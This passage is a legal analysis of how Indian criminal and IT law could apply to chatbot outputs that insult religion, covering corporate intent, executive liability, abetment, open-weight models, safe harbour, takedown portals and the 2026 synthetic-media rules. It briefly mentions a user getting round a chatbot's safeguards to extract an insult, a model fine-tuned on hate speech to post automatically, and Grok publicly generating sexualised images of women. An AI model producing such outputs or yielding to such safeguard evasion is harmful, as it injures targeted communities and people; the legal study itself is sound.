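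Sections 196 and 353 become relevant if the caption sets one community against another. The threshold for an investigation can be low. The Allahabad High Court refused to quash an FIR against Afaq Ahmad, who had allegedly forwarded a message suggesting that his brother was falsely implicated in a case because of his religion. According to Supreme Today's *Interpretation of BNS Section 353 in Digital Communication*, the judges thought that even an underlying implication of religious targeting could fall under section 353(2). These sections fit a joke about a god less well, since it contains no report and need not mention a second community.

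Grok's automated account on X is a real example of version (c), although the company behind Grok is separate from X and shares only a holding firm with it, as LexisNexis' *IT Ministry orders X to 'audit' and cease morphed pictures of women* (2026) explains. When such an account posts the joke, the deployer itself has put the words before the public. The deployer still lacks malice if no employee saw the joke first and the only instruction was to be witty.

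The user in version (c) is the hardest case of the nine. This user neither wrote nor posted the joke but caused a public reply by asking in public. If the prompt demanded abuse that would enrage worshippers, a court could treat the chatbot as the user's instrument. Section 299 also covers attempts. If the user asked only for a joke, the defence that worked for Dhoni should work again. This is a guess, because no Indian ruling settles whether prompting an automatic reply counts as making the insult.

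### Why the model cannot be the accused

Only a person can commit an offence under the BNS, which defines "person" to include a company and any association or body of persons. A model is software that somebody owns or licenses, and a court cannot summon, fine or imprison it. Henderson and colleagues similarly say of American law that an AI system has no money and cannot be sued, and that looking for its state of mind is largely fruitless.

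A prosecutor might argue that the model's words show malice and that the malice belongs to the company. But in *Sanofi India Ltd. v. Central Bureau of Investigation* (2026), the Supreme Court of India held that a company can have a guilty mind only if at least one natural person has that guilty mind in full. So even if the output is spiteful, the prosecutor would have to show that a person had that malice.

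### How a company acquires an intention

Indian courts settled this in three steps. In *Standard Chartered Bank v. Directorate of Enforcement* (2005), companies argued before the Supreme Court that they could not be prosecuted for offences carrying both compulsory imprisonment and a fine, because a company cannot be jailed. The judges held, by three votes to two, that a court can impose the fine alone. A company is exempt only if imprisonment is the sole penalty, and all the BNS speech offences allow a fine. The judges expressly left open whether a company could have a guilty mind.

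The Supreme Court held in *Iridium India Telecom v. Motorola* that companies can commit crimes of intent. The case is reported under 2011, but IndiaCorpLaw's *Some further thoughts on Iridium/Motorola* dates the judgment to 20 October 2010. Iridium had accused Motorola of cheating, and the Bombay High Court had quashed the complaint, partly because it thought a company could not intend to deceive anyone. Many lawyers and some courts assumed that the Supreme Court had also laid down how to find a company's intent, by looking for the people who act as its "directing mind".

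The *Sanofi* judgment of 7 September 2026 rejects that assumption. The case concerned a drug manufacturer that had allegedly bribed a medical officer at an atomic research centre to buy its products at inflated prices. Two judges said that the earlier ruling had decided whether a company can have a guilty mind but not how. The BNS gives no guidance either, so they adapted a three-stage test from English law.

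Suppose a company launches a comedian chatbot. Its head of product despises one religion and writes standing instructions that tell the chatbot to humiliate that religion's followers.

1. A court first looks at the company's constitutional documents and at company law. If they give her the power to make this decision, her state of mind is the company's. They seldom name anyone below the board.
2. If not, the court asks whether the company delegated the power to her, expressly or by implication, and left her real discretion. A head of product who chooses the personas probably qualifies. An engineer who types in instructions that a committee has already settled does not.
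3. If that fails too, the court asks whether the purpose of the offence calls for a special rule that counts her act as the company's. Her seniority may weigh heavily here, although it is never enough by itself.

Even if she passes the test, the company can argue that the circumstances make it wrong to treat her act as its own. The judges admitted that the test is narrow and that convictions will not be easy.

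The refusal to combine several people's states of mind matters most to AI companies, because many people build and release a model. One employee may know from tests that the model often insults a certain faith, another may approve its release, and a third may hate that faith. Under *Sanofi*, their knowledge and hatred do not together amount to malice by the company.

There may be a further barrier to prosecuting a company under section 299. In 2005 the Supreme Court accepted that companies cannot commit crimes that involve "personal malicious intent", and the judges in 2026 repeated the exception without saying which crimes it covers. Section 299 expressly requires malice, so any company accused under it would invoke the exception. But when the Bombay and Madras High Courts listed crimes that a company cannot commit, they named bigamy, rape and perjury, and the Madras court thought that a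 company could be charged with libel. Motorola also had to face a charge of cheating, which requires a dishonest purpose. The exception therefore probably does not cover section 299, but this is also a guess.

It is easier to start a prosecution against a company than to win one. Sanofi asked the court to stop its prosecution because the charge sheet named none of its employees, and the judges refused. An outsider often knows only that someone in the company acted, and the trial can establish who it was. The allegations must still show that some person acted for the company, that the act relates to the offence, and that a guilty mind is not inherently improbable. A complaint about one joke that a model generated by random sampling could fail on all three points, and the company could then ask a High Court to quash it.

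### Executives

A company's intention cannot be attributed to the people who run it. The leading case is the Supreme Court of India's *Sunil Bharti Mittal v. Central Bureau of Investigation* (2015). Investigators looking into the allocation of mobile phone spectrum had charged a former official and three telecom companies. The trial judge also summoned Mittal, who chaired one of the companies, and two other executives, because he considered each to be his company's "alter ego". The Supreme Court held that the judge had applied the principle in reverse, since a controlling person's guilt can make the company guilty, but a charge against the company is not evidence against that person.

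An executive can therefore be prosecuted only if there is evidence of an active role and criminal intent, or if a statute makes people in charge liable for the company's offence. The Supreme Court took the same approach in a later ruling on three Bank of Baroda officers. *Supreme Court Rules No Vicarious Liability of Company Officers for IPC Offences* reports that the court required clear material on each officer's precise role and rejected prosecution based only on a job title.

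This rule is firm, but police do not always follow it when they register a case. In July 2026 the cyber crime police in Hyderabad named Arun Srinivas, the head of Meta in India, as a co-accused over manipulated videos of the prime minister on Instagram, according to The Week's *FIR filed against Meta India head over morphed PM Modi videos* (2026). One complainant sat on a social media committee of the prime minister's party, and the other supported the party. The Information Technology Act makes people in charge of a company liable for its offences under that Act. The BNS speech sections have no equivalent provision, so an allegation under them would need evidence of what Srinivas himself did.

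### How technical design bears on fault

If the law requires a human being with a guilty mind, the next step is to look for one among the people who design and run the system. Henderson and colleagues made an early attempt when ChatGPT was less than a year old, examining American law on defamation, speech that forms part of a crime, and speech that leads to death or injury. They did not cover religious insult, but much of their reasoning about fault also applies to it.

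They argue that a company acts voluntarily when it builds a system to answer prompts, even though nobody there decides how to answer a particular one. Whether the output counts as the company's own statement depends partly on the request. They imagine four prompts that each lead a chatbot to say that a man called Brian Lee committed a crime. The first asks what the chatbot can say about him, and the second asks what crimes he has committed. The false accusation comes from the system in the first case and probably in the second. The third asks for facts to support a claim that he committed a robbery, which they find ambiguous. The fourth asks for a story about a robber with his name, so the system has supplied fiction on request, and a user who reposts it as fact is the one who defames him.

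The same scale applies to religion. An insult comes from the system if a user asks who Ram was and gets abuse, but it comes largely from the user if they ask for the most insulting joke possible.

Henderson and colleagues also distinguish general from specific knowledge. Every developer has general knowledge, but American courts have tended to require more, such as knowledge that the system keeps repeating a particular falsehood, or a deliberate effort to avoid finding out. By this standard, a company has general knowledge if an internal test shows that a small share of answers about deities are abusive, and specific knowledge once it receives a complaint with a prompt that produces the same insult nearly every time.

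The human feedback that developers use to reduce harmful outputs also leaves records showing what the company knew. A company that never checked for such outputs might appear more innocent, which gives developers a reason not to check. The problem is smaller under section 299, because the offence requires malice and knowledge alone does not prove it. Efforts to prevent insults are also good evidence of a decent purpose.

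A company's training choices can also expose it to liability. In one of their examples, a company tells its human raters to always reward helpfulness, with no exception for requests to assist in a crime. They think a developer is most likely to become liable this way, but expect such cases to be rare. For defamation by AI, they would drop the state-of-mind requirement and ask whether the company used standard practices to reduce the risk. That test may suit a claim for damages, but it would drastically change an offence that is defended as constitutional because it requires malice.

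Debate in 2025 and 2026 has turned to wider notions of fault, such as Hilbert's foreseeability and Ashton's indirect intent. Neither would satisfy section 299, because a company can be almost certain that some users will receive insults and still have no malice towards believers. Indirect intent could matter more under section 196, where the courts require intention but not malice. Indian scholarship offers less help, especially on companies whose products generate speech. The judges in *Sanofi* remarked that surprisingly little Indian writing exists on corporate crime.

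### Abetment, notice and loosened filters

A company that did not commit the insult might still have abetted the user who did. Under section 45 of the BNS, a person abets an act by instigating it, by joining a conspiracy to do it, or by intentionally aiding it through an act or an illegal omission. The requirement of intent matters most here. In *Shri Ram v State of U.P.*, a murder case reported in 1975, the Supreme Court held that proving the crime could not have happened without the alleged abettor's help is not enough. A company whose general-purpose chatbot supplies the joke in version (b) is therefore fairly clearly not an abettor. A company that advertised ready-made insults for posting outside mosques would be at much greater risk of liability.

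Police may add charges of joint responsibility early. The Supreme Court of India (2025) records that the FIR against Imran Pratapgarhi included section 57, on abetting an offence by the public or by more than ten people, and section 3(5), on acts that several people commit with a common intention. Telangana Today (2026) reports that police also cited section 3(5) in a Kerala case over election material, in which they named X Corp alongside a user. Common intention requires a shared plan, and running the service that a user chose does not show one.

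Indian courts have taken a broader view of abetment by executives in corruption cases, as the International Bar Association's *Expanding the net* describes. But those rulings are a poor guide to speech cases, because the anti-corruption statute also has its own clause on the guilt of people in control.

Official notice can change a company's legal position, because the company can no longer say that it did not know about the outputs. In January 2026 the IT ministry wrote to X about sexualised images of women that Grok had produced at users' request. The ministry warned that failure to comply could lead to action under "any law including the IT Act and the BNS", according to LexisNexis. X replied within days, and the ministry was reportedly dissatisfied and asked for more information, according to Mondaq's *Concerns mount around AI guardrails as Grok goes on an undressing spree* (2026).

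The significance of that knowledge depends on the offence. Section 299 requires malice, and a company that ignores a complaint may only be careless or greedy. The risk is greater under section 353, where the prosecution can prove a likelihood of enmity instead of intent. If a chatbot account kept posting a false rumour about a religious community after the company had learned of it, a court could infer that someone at the company was willing to let it continue. But the Supreme Court said in *Bilal Ahmad Kaloo* that the rumour offence requires a guilty mind. A prosecutor might also call the failure to act an "illegal omission" and charge abetment, but would have to identify a legal duty that the company broke and show that the company meant to help the user. It is unclear how far a court would go.

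Much the same applies to loosening filters on purpose. Companies do this for ordinary reasons, such as when a filter blocks history students' questions about blasphemy trials. A decision to allow more jokes about religion shows a willingness to take risks. It is evidence of malice only if the person who made it wanted believers to suffer, and proof of that would probably be in internal messages that police see only after an investigation has begun.

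### Altered models and open weights

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Henderson and colleagues mention a researcher who fine-tuned a model on hate speech from the online forum 4chan and then let it post there automatically. Someone who did the same with material abusing a religion would be both developer and deployer of the altered model, and their choice of training examples would be strong evidence of purpose. This is the clearest way to commit the insult offence without writing or reading any of the outputs, although no Indian case has tested it.

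The developer of the original model is in a better position. Henderson and colleagues reason that the more a third party changes a system, through training or elaborate prompts, the more sense it makes to hold that third party responsible. They see more room for a negligence claim against the original developer, on the ground that reasonable precautions would have prevented the misuse, but the Indian speech offences do not punish negligence.

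A developer who releases open weights knows that some people will strip out the safeguards, but this general knowledge falls short of intentional aid. A complaint after the release changes little, since the developer cannot recall the model. The complaint could matter for the next version, particularly if the developer releases that version with the same fault and advertises that it will produce insults. Otherwise, the developer is very unlikely to be criminally liable for a user's post.

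### A user who provokes the output in order to complain

Some users may want an insult so that they can report it. A man might spend an hour getting round a chatbot's safeguards, obtain an obscene line about a goddess, crop the screenshot to show only the last answer, and go to the police. If the case stays in version (a), the company's defence is even stronger than usual, because its safeguards show that it was trying to prevent such output. The Delhi High Court's rule that a complainant must have come across the material and personally taken offence might also defeat his complaint, because he asked for the material himself, though that would be a new use of the rule.

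His own liability depends on what he does with the screenshot. Showing it to the police is not an insult to anyone's religion. If he posts it with a call to boycott the company, section 299 should not apply, because his purpose is to condemn the words, even though he spreads them much further than the chatbot did. If he posts it to turn Hindus against another community that he blames for the joke, section 196 may apply. If he hides the prompts and accuses a named employee of a crime that he knows the employee did not commit, he risks prosecution under section 248 of the BNS, which punishes false charges made with intent to injure.

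Police can guard against this without much effort by asking for the whole conversation, and asking the deployer for its own log, before they register a case. They have time to do this during the preliminary inquiry under the BNSS.

### Companies outside India

Most of the best-known chatbots belong to foreign companies. The BNS applies to anyone who commits an offence within India, whatever their nationality, even if they act from abroad. In *Mobarik Ali Ahmed v State of Bombay* (1957), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a Pakistani businessman who had cheated a buyer in Bombay through messages and telephone calls from Karachi. By analogy, a chatbot's answer takes effect where the user reads it. The analogy is good but imperfect, because a victim of cheating loses something in a particular place, while section 299 requires no result.

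Section 1(5) of the code also extends to acts abroad, covering offences by Indian citizens anywhere and by anyone "targeting a computer resource located in India". The second part seems to be meant for hacking, and a joke that appears on a phone in Delhi does not obviously target the phone. Section 48 covers a person outside India who abets an offence inside it, so in principle it would apply to a foreign developer that deliberately helped a user in India to insult a religion.

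These offences are hard to enforce against companies based in the United States. The extradition treaty between India and the United States covers only conduct that both countries punish by more than a year in prison, and the United States does not punish religious insult. India would also struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the country. The authorities therefore tend to put pressure on the company's Indian subsidiary and its staff, who may sell advertising or provide support without any control over the model. A subsidiary is a separate legal person, so a prosecutor would have to show that one of its own people acted with the required intent. A more practical option for the government is to threaten to remove the safe harbour that online platforms depend on, as it did in its notice to X over Grok.

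## India's rules for online platforms and synthetic media

Section 79 of the Information Technology Act, 2000 (IT Act) gives platforms safe harbour from liability for what their users post. The threat to remove it gives the Indian government real leverage, because few platforms could answer in court for everything their users post. A company that loses safe harbour falls under the ordinary law, where a prosecutor would still have to prove malice to convict it of a religious insult. But officials can also demand the removal of material under the IT Act and the IT Rules, without having to prove anyone's intent.

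### The conditions of safe harbour

Section 79(1), as reproduced in Indian Kanoon's *Section 79 in The Information Technology Act, 2000*, protects an intermediary from liability for "third party information" that it hosts or makes available. It overrides other laws, so it covers criminal charges as well as civil claims. To qualify, an intermediary must satisfy either 79(2)(a) or 79(2)(b), and all the other conditions in the table.

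| Provision | Condition | A user's post on a social network | A chatbot's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79(1) | The information comes from a third party | Met | Disputed |
| 79(2)(a) | The company only gives access to a system that carries or stores other people's information | Arguable | Hard to meet |
| 79(2)(b) | The company does not start the transmission, choose the receiver, or choose or change the content | Usually met, though officials now question ranking by algorithm | The user starts the exchange and receives the answer, but the model composes the content |
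| 79(2)(c) | The company exercises due diligence and follows the government's guidelines | Depends on its conduct | Depends on its conduct |
| 79(3)(a) | The company has not conspired in, abetted, aided or induced the unlawful act | Usually met | Depends on its design and instructions |
| 79(3)(b) | The company quickly removes unlawful material once it knows of it or the government notifies it | It can delete the post | It can delete a stored answer, but the model may produce another |

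The due diligence condition (also reproduced by the legal site Lawgist) makes safe harbour depend on following the IT Rules. The ministry can therefore add requirements by amending the rules, without going back to Parliament. The government told the upper house that platforms that neglect these duties lose safe harbour and face prosecution under any applicable law (Rajya Sabha, 2024).

### A tool that follows instructions, or a publisher

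The IT Act defines an intermediary in relation to a particular electronic record, and the definition includes anyone who provides "any service" with respect to that record for someone else. A company's status can therefore differ from one record to the next. In September 2026 the government questioned whether Meta is an intermediary for the advertisements on its platforms, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre questions Meta's 'intermediary' status over Facebook, Instagram ads* (2026). Similarly, X could be an intermediary for a user's post but not for Grok's reply to it.

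On one reading, the chatbot is a tool that carries out the user's instruction. The user types the prompt and receives the answer, so the company neither starts the transmission nor chooses the recipient. The words "any service" in the definition are broad enough to cover drafting and editing software, and nobody treats the maker of a word processor as the publisher of its customers' letters. The argument is strongest when the user supplies most of the content, for instance by pasting in a sermon to translate or uploading a photograph to alter.

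The publisher reading looks at where the content comes from. A user who asks who Ram was supplies one short question and receives several paragraphs that no third party wrote. The model generated the text, and the company influenced its wording through training and standing instructions. On this view the company has selected the information, which section 79(2)(b) forbids. The Calcutta High Court's provisional view of ChatGPT as an "originator" supports this reading, but the definition of that term is less decisive than it seems, because it covers both a person who generates a message and one who causes it to be generated, as a user does with a prompt. However, the message must go to another person, and in a private chat only the company sends the answer to someone else.

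The publisher reading fits the statute better when a chatbot composes an answer from a short question. Many answers fall in between, such as a summary of five web pages to which the chatbot adds one sentence of its own.

The government has avoided saying whether chatbots are intermediaries, which leaves each company to guess. In July 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether they are, and whether separate guidelines would distinguish systems that lead users to other people's content from systems that generate their own. According to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, replied that it depends on the nature of the service and the functions it performs.

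Officials are considering ending blanket safe harbour protection for social networks that use algorithms to rank or promote posts, with an exemption for person-to-person messaging, according to Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026). The talks are preliminary, and the change would require amending the Act. If ranking users' posts is too active a role for safe harbour, then generating new text with AI must be too.

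If a chatbot company is a publisher rather than an intermediary, it has no safe harbour, but it can also argue that it does not owe the due diligence duties that the IT Rules place on intermediaries. Regulators may not want that outcome. One person Scroll.in interviewed in 2024 made this argument about the main content rule, saying that a chatbot's answers are not third party information that the company hosts for someone else.

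### Religious enmity in rule 3(1)(b)

That content rule, rule 3(1)(b), requires an intermediary to make reasonable efforts to stop users from hosting or sharing eleven kinds of material. One is material that promotes enmity between groups on grounds of religion or caste "with the intent to incite violence", wording that the government added in October 2022. This category is narrower than section 196 of the BNS, which covers hatred and ill-will even if nobody calls for violence.

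The rule covers insults to religion only through its last category, information that violates any law in force, including section 299. A platform that applied this category on its own initiative would have to decide whether a user who posted a joke about a god acted with malice. In *Shreya Singhal*, the Supreme Court doubted that companies such as Google and Facebook could judge which of millions of complaints were legitimate, and held that a company has "actual knowledge" under section 79(3)(b) only when it receives a court order or a government notification.

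### Blocking orders, removal notices and Sahyog

The government has two ways to get material taken offline, with very different safeguards. Section 69A of the IT Act lets the central government order blocking on a short list of grounds, including public order, state security and preventing incitement to related serious offences. Hurt religious feelings are not on the list, so an order against a blasphemous image has to be based on a risk to public order or on incitement. Rules from 2009 provide for written reasons, a committee of officials and, except in emergencies, a chance for the intermediary or the author to respond. The Supreme Court upheld section 69A in *Shreya Singhal*, partly because of these safeguards. The rules also keep the orders confidential. If an intermediary disobeys an order, those responsible face up to seven years in prison.

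Section 79(3)(b) is an exception to safe harbour and does not expressly empower anyone to order removal. In practice, central and state officers use it to send notices about material they consider unlawful, and a company that ignores a notice risks losing its protection. This route is much easier for a police officer handling a complaint, because it involves no committee or hearing and the grounds are wider. A notice can allege a breach of section 299 without claiming any danger to the state.

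Since 2024, many of these notices have gone through Sahyog, an online portal under the Home Ministry. Verdictum's *No Social Media Platform Can Treat Indian Marketplace As A Mere Playground* describes it as a channel through which the government and its agencies notify intermediaries of unlawful material. X Corp, which runs X, challenged the system in the Karnataka High Court in 2025. It argued that officers may order blocking only under section 69A, with the 2009 safeguards, and that Sahyog let them avoid both.

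Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed X Corp's petition on 24 September 2025. According to Bar and Bench's *Social media can't be left in a state of anarchic freedom*, he remarked that no platform may treat the Indian marketplace as a mere playground. James (2026), in *Karnataka High Court Issues Notice To Centre On X Corp's Appeal*, explains that the judge read section 79(3)(b) as authorising blocking orders on its own. The judge also held that X cannot rely on the constitution's free speech guarantee, because it is an American company and the guarantee belongs to citizens.

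Critics attacked both the reasoning and the result. JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025) points out that the constitutional guarantee of equality, which also restrains arbitrary state action, protects foreign companies. The Leaflet's *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC’s decision upholding Sahyog portal* criticises the 351-page judgment for "paying lip service" to the limits on speech restrictions. The point about citizenship also does not address X's main argument, because whether a statute gives an officer a certain power cannot depend on the nationality of the company that asks.

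X appealed on 14 November 2025, according to Plumber's *X Corp Moves Karnataka High Court In Appeal Against Ruling* (2025). To answer the judge's finding that it meant to defy Indian law, X disclosed that it had received 29,118 government removal requests between January and June 2025, about 160 a day, and had complied with 26,641 (91.49%), according to LexisNexis' *X Corp challenges legality of ‘Sahyog’ portal takedown process before Karnataka HC*. The figures do not show how many requests concerned religion or AI, or how many of the removed posts were lawful.

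In March 2026, the High Court asked the government to respond to X Corp's appeal. X complained that authorities across the country were using the Sahyog portal outside the statutory blocking process, according to South First's *Karnataka HC seeks Union government's response on X Corp's petition* (2026). The central government then asked the Supreme Court to take over the appeal and three related cases. Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal* reports that the Supreme Court stayed all four on 22 July. The government wants the Supreme Court to decide whether section 79(3)(b) is constitutional, according to Hindustan Times' *SC stays pleas in HCs against Sahyog portal* (2026).

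The stay suspended the lawsuits but left the portal running. LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026) reports that in August X was asking the court to modify a direction to join Sahyog. According to Free Press Journal's *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra’s Plea Against Sahyog Portal Sine Die*, the Bombay High Court indefinitely adjourned petitions by the comedian Kunal Kamra and the lawyer Haresh Jagtiani because of the stay. Their petitions also challenge the related IT Rules. Both men are Indian citizens, so unlike X they can invoke the right to free speech directly.

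The government had meanwhile tightened the procedure a little through amendments to rule 3(1)(d), in force since 15 November 2025. Only senior officers can now issue removal notices, which must state the legal basis and the exact location of the material. The official site Digital India presents the changes as making removal transparent, proportionate and accountable. They answer the complaint that junior police could send vague demands, but they do not give the author a hearing, and a chatbot's answers seldom have an exact location to state.

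### The advisories of March 2024

The ministry first tried to control AI models in a letter on 1 March 2024, after a minister accused Google's Gemini chatbot of breaking the IT Rules with an answer about the prime minister. The ministry advised platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to users in India. It also told them to label such models as fallible, to ensure that their models did not enable content that rule 3(1)(b) bars, and to report back within 15 days.

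Developers objected that all models make mistakes, so nobody could say which were reliable, and that the IT Act has no licensing system for software. Within days the minister said that the permission requirement was aimed at large platforms and did not apply to start-ups, although the advisory made no such distinction. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with a second one that dropped the permission and reporting requirements but kept the labels and the duty concerning unlawful content.

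The legal force of such letters was doubtful, but this may change. In August 2026 an official said the ministry might soon notify a rule requiring intermediaries to follow its advisories, directions and guidelines or risk legal action, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). Such a rule would make a demand like the one of 1 March much harder to ignore, though a company could still argue in court that a rule cannot create a licensing power that is not in the Act.

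### The Grok notice of January 2026

The clearest test so far of safe harbour for a built-in chatbot was a dispute about sexual images. Around the new year, X users replied to photographs of women by asking Grok to undress them, and Grok's account posted the results publicly. In a notice dated 2 January 2026, the ministry gave X 72 hours to remove unlawful images, review Grok's technical design and safeguards, and report what it had done. The ministry warned that X could otherwise lose its protection under section 79.

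X said publicly that people who prompt Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who upload it. This position treats Grok as a tool and the user as the responsible party. Officials quoted in the Indian press said that X's first reply described its policies at length but gave too little detail about what it had done. On 11 January they said that X had accepted its mistake, blocked about 3,500 items, deleted more than 600 accounts and promised to follow Indian law. X later stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes.

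The ministry did not adopt the publisher reading either. It assumed that X had safe harbour when it threatened to remove it, and it treated the images as a failure of an intermediary's due diligence. The ministry could not have carried out the threat alone, because section 79 is a defence, and a court decides whether it applies when somebody sues or prosecutes the company. X gave way before that happened, so the dispute produced no ruling.

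The episode is good evidence of how much pressure a ministry can apply in ten days, but it doesn't establish much about the law. It also differs from a dispute over a religious joke because the women were identifiable victims, the images plausibly broke obscenity and privacy laws that do not require malice, and few people defended the images.

### The amendment of February 2026

The ministry notified broader amendments to the IT Rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect on 20 February. It had published a draft the previous October, before the Grok dispute. The amended rules define synthetically generated information (SGI) as audio, images or video that a computer resource creates or alters so that it "appears to be real, authentic or true". It must also depict a person or event in a way that viewers are likely to find indistinguishable from a real one. Vikaspedia's *Information Technology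 (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, a government reference page, gives the full wording.

The definition does not cover text. JSA (2026), an Indian law firm, says it probably excludes written answers, summaries and code, unless they result in a false document or false electronic record. A fake police circular about a riot might fall under that exception. The omission of text is curious because Prasada listed synthetic text among the deepfake threats when he described the framework to Parliament in August, according to Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). The rules also exclude routine editing, and ThePrint cites the ministry's examples of removing background noise, steadying a shaky video and correcting colours.

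A company that offers a tool for making SGI has four main duties.

- It must use reasonable technical measures, which can include automated filters, to stop users from making SGI that breaks any law. Freshfields, an international law firm, notes that the rules single out four categories, one of which is deceptive depictions of real people or events.
- It must label lawful SGI prominently and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata that identifies the tool. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* sets out these requirements. The draft would have made a visual label cover a tenth of the image, but the ministry dropped that.
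- It must warn users that instructing the tool to make unlawful SGI can lead to punishment, removal of the content, suspension of the account and, where the law requires it, disclosure of their identity.
- It must act promptly once it becomes aware of a violation, and Bar and Bench (2026) lists this among the new obligations. This goes further than waiting for an order.

All intermediaries must also remind users of the intermediary's rules and the consequences of breaking them at least once every three months (SCC Online, 2026). Social media platforms with more than five million registered users in India must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetically generated information (SGI), check the answer by technical means and label content confirmed to be SGI.

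The drafting shows some haste. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), published in the official gazette six days after the rules took effect, corrects two passages that cited the code of criminal procedure instead of the BNS.

The warning to users fits the tool reading well, since it treats the person who gives the instruction as a wrongdoer. The preventive duty is closer to the publisher reading, since it depends on the idea that the company controls what its tool produces. The rules place both duties on an "intermediary", so they presuppose that at least some generators are intermediaries. But a rule made under the Act cannot widen the Act's own definition. A company that wanted to resist these duties could still argue that it is not an intermediary, though it would then give up safe harbour.

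Religious insult is especially difficult to prevent. An image generator can be trained to recognise a prophet's name or a burning scripture, but the offence in section 299 requires malice, which a filter cannot detect. A historian, a grieving believer and someone who wants to start a riot might all request the same picture, so a careful company will refuse all three.

The best-known change gives an intermediary three hours, instead of 36, to remove unlawful material after a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised officer. MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, a set of answers to common questions, also lists shorter deadlines for complaints about nudity, sexual or morphed images (two hours instead of 24) and for certain other removal requests (36 hours instead of 72). LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026) notes that these deadlines apply to all content, so they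 cover typed posts as well as deepfakes.

### A video, a cartoon and a text

Three examples show how unevenly the rules apply to religious material. In the first, a user generates a realistic video of men smashing the idols in a named temple, an attack that never happened. In the second, a user generates an obvious cartoon mocking a deity. In the third, a chatbot answers a question with a written insult to the same deity, and the user posts it on a large social network.

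| Duty | Fake video of the shrine | Cartoon of the deity | Insulting text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it SGI? | Yes | No, because it does not look real | No, because it is text |
| Must the tool try to prevent it? | Yes, as a deceptive depiction of an event | Not under the SGI rules | Not under the SGI rules |
| Must the tool label it and add metadata? | Only if it is lawful, for instance as a clearly fictional film scene | No | No |
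| Must a large platform ask the uploader about SGI? | Yes, then check and label or remove it | Yes, but no label follows | Yes, but no label follows |
| Does rule 3(1)(b) cover it? | Probably, as misinformation and possibly as incitement | Only if it breaks a law such as section 299 | Only if it breaks a law such as section 299 |
| Removal within three hours of an order or notice? | Yes | Yes, once posted | Yes, for the posted copy |

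Nearly every duty in the rules applies to the video. A label would not necessarily make it acceptable, because the rules bar tools from generating some SGI and require them to label other SGI. Nishith Desai Associates, another Indian firm, treats this distinction as central to the scheme. A director would probably be permitted to generate a shrine's destruction for a historical film, since nobody would take the scene for news. But the clip becomes deceptive if someone cuts it out of the film, crops out the label and posts it with yesterday's date. The generator cannot predict this reuse, and the metadata may be the only trace of where the clip came from.

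The cartoon falls outside the SGI rules however offensive it is. A photorealistic image of a deity is harder to classify. Nobody is likely to mistake a figure with four arms for a real person, but a lifelike image of Ram drinking in a modern bar might look like a photograph of an actor. The definition would then become relevant because the image looks real, regardless of the insult.

For the text, the social network has safe harbour as the host of a user's post, and keeps it by removing the post on time. The chatbot company has no duty under the SGI rules to label, prevent or warn about text. If it is an intermediary, it has the older duty of reasonable efforts under rule 3(1)(b). If it is a publisher, the insult is its own content and the company must rely on its lack of malice. The government's most detailed AI rules therefore apply least to chatbot jokes, the kind of output that set off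 the complaints about Meta AI.

### Three hours and lawful speech

The three-hour deadline leaves platforms very little time to judge whether a cartoon is a malicious insult. Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, warns that platforms may rely more on automated systems, which could lead them to remove lawful parody, satire and political comment. He also expects smaller companies to struggle with the cost. The amended rules also give platforms an incentive to remove material. They include an assurance that removing material in compliance with the rules does not endanger a platform's safe harbour, but no comparable assurance for a platform that keeps a post up because it believes the post is lawful.

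The government's main reason for the shorter deadline is that a false video does most of its damage early. Officials told Singh's newspaper, The Pioneer, that 36 hours was too long once content had gone viral. Another report, in Business Standard, quoted an official as saying that "time is of the essence" with deepfakes and intimate images. This reasoning fits the fake shrine video, because a crowd could gather outside a mosque long before a 36-hour review ended. It is much weaker for the cartoon and the joke, which deceive nobody. Keeping the three-hour deadline for deceptive or intimate material and allowing more time for insults would have met most of the government's concern.

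Officials also plan to let people ask platforms to remove deepfakes that involve them, without first going to the police or a court. This would help a priest whose face appears in a fake video, but it might not help a worshipper who objects to a picture of a god, since the picture does not depict the worshipper.

The notices have been hard to contest because users often do not see them. *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'* (Singh, 2026), a News Minute report by a different journalist of that name, describes journalists, activists and political parties whose posts disappeared from Meta's platforms and X with little explanation after notices under section 79(3)(b). On 2 December 2026, Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported a new advisory that calls on platforms to share these notices with affected users, including the action taken and the alleged violation. The advisory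 does not cover orders under section 69A. A user who receives a notice can see which law an officer thinks the post broke and go to a High Court, though by then the post will usually have been offline for some time.

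## Complaints and police cases in India

Blocking orders are confidential and users seldom see removal notices, so most of what the public knows about AI and religious offence in India comes from press reports of complaints and police cases. People mostly blamed the company when a chatbot gave an offensive answer, and the dispute went to ministers and officials. For offensive images and videos, they blamed whoever had posted them, and police often opened a case.

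### Disputes over chatbots

In January 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Indian users shared screenshots in which it joked about Hindu figures such as Krishna but declined to joke about Jesus or Muhammad. Hindu nationalist commentators accused the chatbot of bias against Hinduism. The later row over Meta AI was much the same.

In both cases, people objected partly to unequal treatment, which the Indian speech offences do not cover. The insult offence punishes a malicious insult to one religion, regardless of how the speaker treats other religions. Uneven refusals could at most be weak evidence of malice, because they may only reflect which examples a company happened to use in post-training. Neither dispute appears to have led to an FIR.

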